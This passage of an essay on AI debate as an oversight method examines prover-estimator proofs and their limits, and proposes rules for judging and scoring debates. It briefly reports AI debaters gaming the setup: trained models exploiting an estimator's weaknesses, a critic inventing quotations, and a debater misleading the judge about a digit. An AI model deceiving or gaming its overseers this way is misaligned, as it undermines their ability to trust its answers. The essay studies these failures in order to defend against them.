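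The same defence could defeat an honest prover, because an estimator can also give low probabilities to true claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the honest argument is stable, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, where ρ is fairly small. In one of their examples, two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. Overturning that majority would require half of all studies to find otherwise, and ρ is 4. For an argument that needs all ten of its steps to be right, ρ is 10, and it grows with each added step.

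When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the prover's claim even if it is true. This is safer than accepting false arguments, but it excludes long chains of reasoning in which every step matters, as in many mathematical proofs. The prover must also be able to answer every smaller claim that its argument depends on. An expert who knows the answer from experience may have no such argument.

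The remaining assumptions concern the training. The estimator has to learn a nearly optimal response to whatever the prover does, and the proof assumes it has considerably more computing power than the prover. The proof's bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each level. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten, so each level can have only a few claims.

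The guaranteed reward for honesty can also be tiny. For d levels it is 1/ρ^(d+1), or 1/4,096 when ρ is 4 and d is 5. An honest prover might do better in practice, but a signal this small would be easy to lose in training noise. The theorem also needed a correction because the 2025 version defined stability in a way that made the main proof wrong. A version dated July 2026 repairs the proof with a new definition.

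In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried the protocol on reading-comprehension questions. They trained two copies of a small Llama model, one as the prover and one as the estimator, while larger models judged the final claims. The two copies settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed little information. Guan and Hou conclude that the right incentives don't ensure that training will produce the right behaviour.

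Guan and Hou's conclusion is reasonable, but their experiment is weak evidence against the protocol. The models had only about a billion parameters, and the prover received at most 20 updates. Guan and Hou also used answers from the larger models to train the estimator to match the correct probabilities, instead of training it with the reward in the theorem. A larger model trained on the original rewards might do better or might fail in the same way.

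### Better rules for a debate

Certified quotations are an easy improvement when the evidence is in a text. Software can check each quotation against the text and mark any that doesn't match, which would have caught the quotations that Kenton's critic invented. A debater can still quote selectively, so the opponent should be able to show the judge the surrounding passage.

The rules should also let a debater show that something is missing. In the experiment with handwritten digits, debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. A dishonest debater could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, because the honest debater could not reveal the gap where an 8 would have a line. A debater arguing about a story has the same problem if the opponent invents a scene that isn't in it. A search tool that the judge can see would help.

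A way to check claims can work even if it's rarely used. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people describe a photograph to a judge who can't see it, and each may reveal one pixel. If Alice says a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, the judge can believe Alice. In informal games, the honest side usually won.

Cross-examination deals with debaters who change what they mean. Barnes and Christiano save a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no access to anything said since. If a debater used "heavy" to mean mass at the start and later uses it to mean weight, the copy's answer will expose the switch. This is possible only with AI debaters, and it adds more text for the judge to read.

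A designer should have the same model argue both sides, with equal time and access to the same evidence. Otherwise the judge might just be choosing the more capable debater. Carro and colleagues did this, and had the debaters write each round at the same time because earlier work suggested judges can favour whoever speaks second. They also ran every debate in both orders. The drawback is that copies of one model share blind spots, so both may miss an error that a different model would catch.

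The experimenter should pay judges for accuracy, preferably in a way that rewards them for admitting doubt. One method is to pay 1 − (1 − p)² dollars, where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer. A judge who is 70 per cent sure earns 79 cents on average by saying so and 70 cents by claiming to be certain. Paying for accuracy requires questions with known answers, which the experimenter can mix in with the others.

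The debaters need a similar rule when they state probabilities. In Barnes and Christiano's example, a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. If the judge picks whoever was closer to the outcome, a debater who says 99.99 per cent beats an honest one 98 per cent of the time. Scoring by the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome removes this advantage. Relative to the honest debater, the exaggerator gains 0.02 when the claim is true and loses 5.3 when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09.

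Judges should also be able to abstain. When Carro and colleagues pooled their human verdicts after debate, 61.3 per cent were correct, compared with 74.0 per cent of those with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy to only 75.0 per cent and left 27.6 per cent of the verdicts. The designer should therefore report how often judges abstain and how accurate they are when they don't.

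In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues let debates end in a draw during training, but this did no better than having no critic. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if it could justify this against an opponent. Otherwise, debaters could learn to say that every question is too hard.

If several people judge the same debate, they should vote separately. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of human judges, accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. Having the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. Groups of AI judges that had to reach agreement became less accurate, mostly because those who were right gave in.

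The main result should be the judge's accuracy, reported alongside the accuracy of the same kind of judge without a debate. The debaters' overall win rate doesn't measure this, because it is always 50 per cent when copies of one model argue opposite sides. If the debates are for training, the designer also needs to check the answers that the trained model gives on its own. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, those answers improved while the critic was misleading the judge, so the judge's accuracy and the quality of the model's own answers can move in opposite directions.
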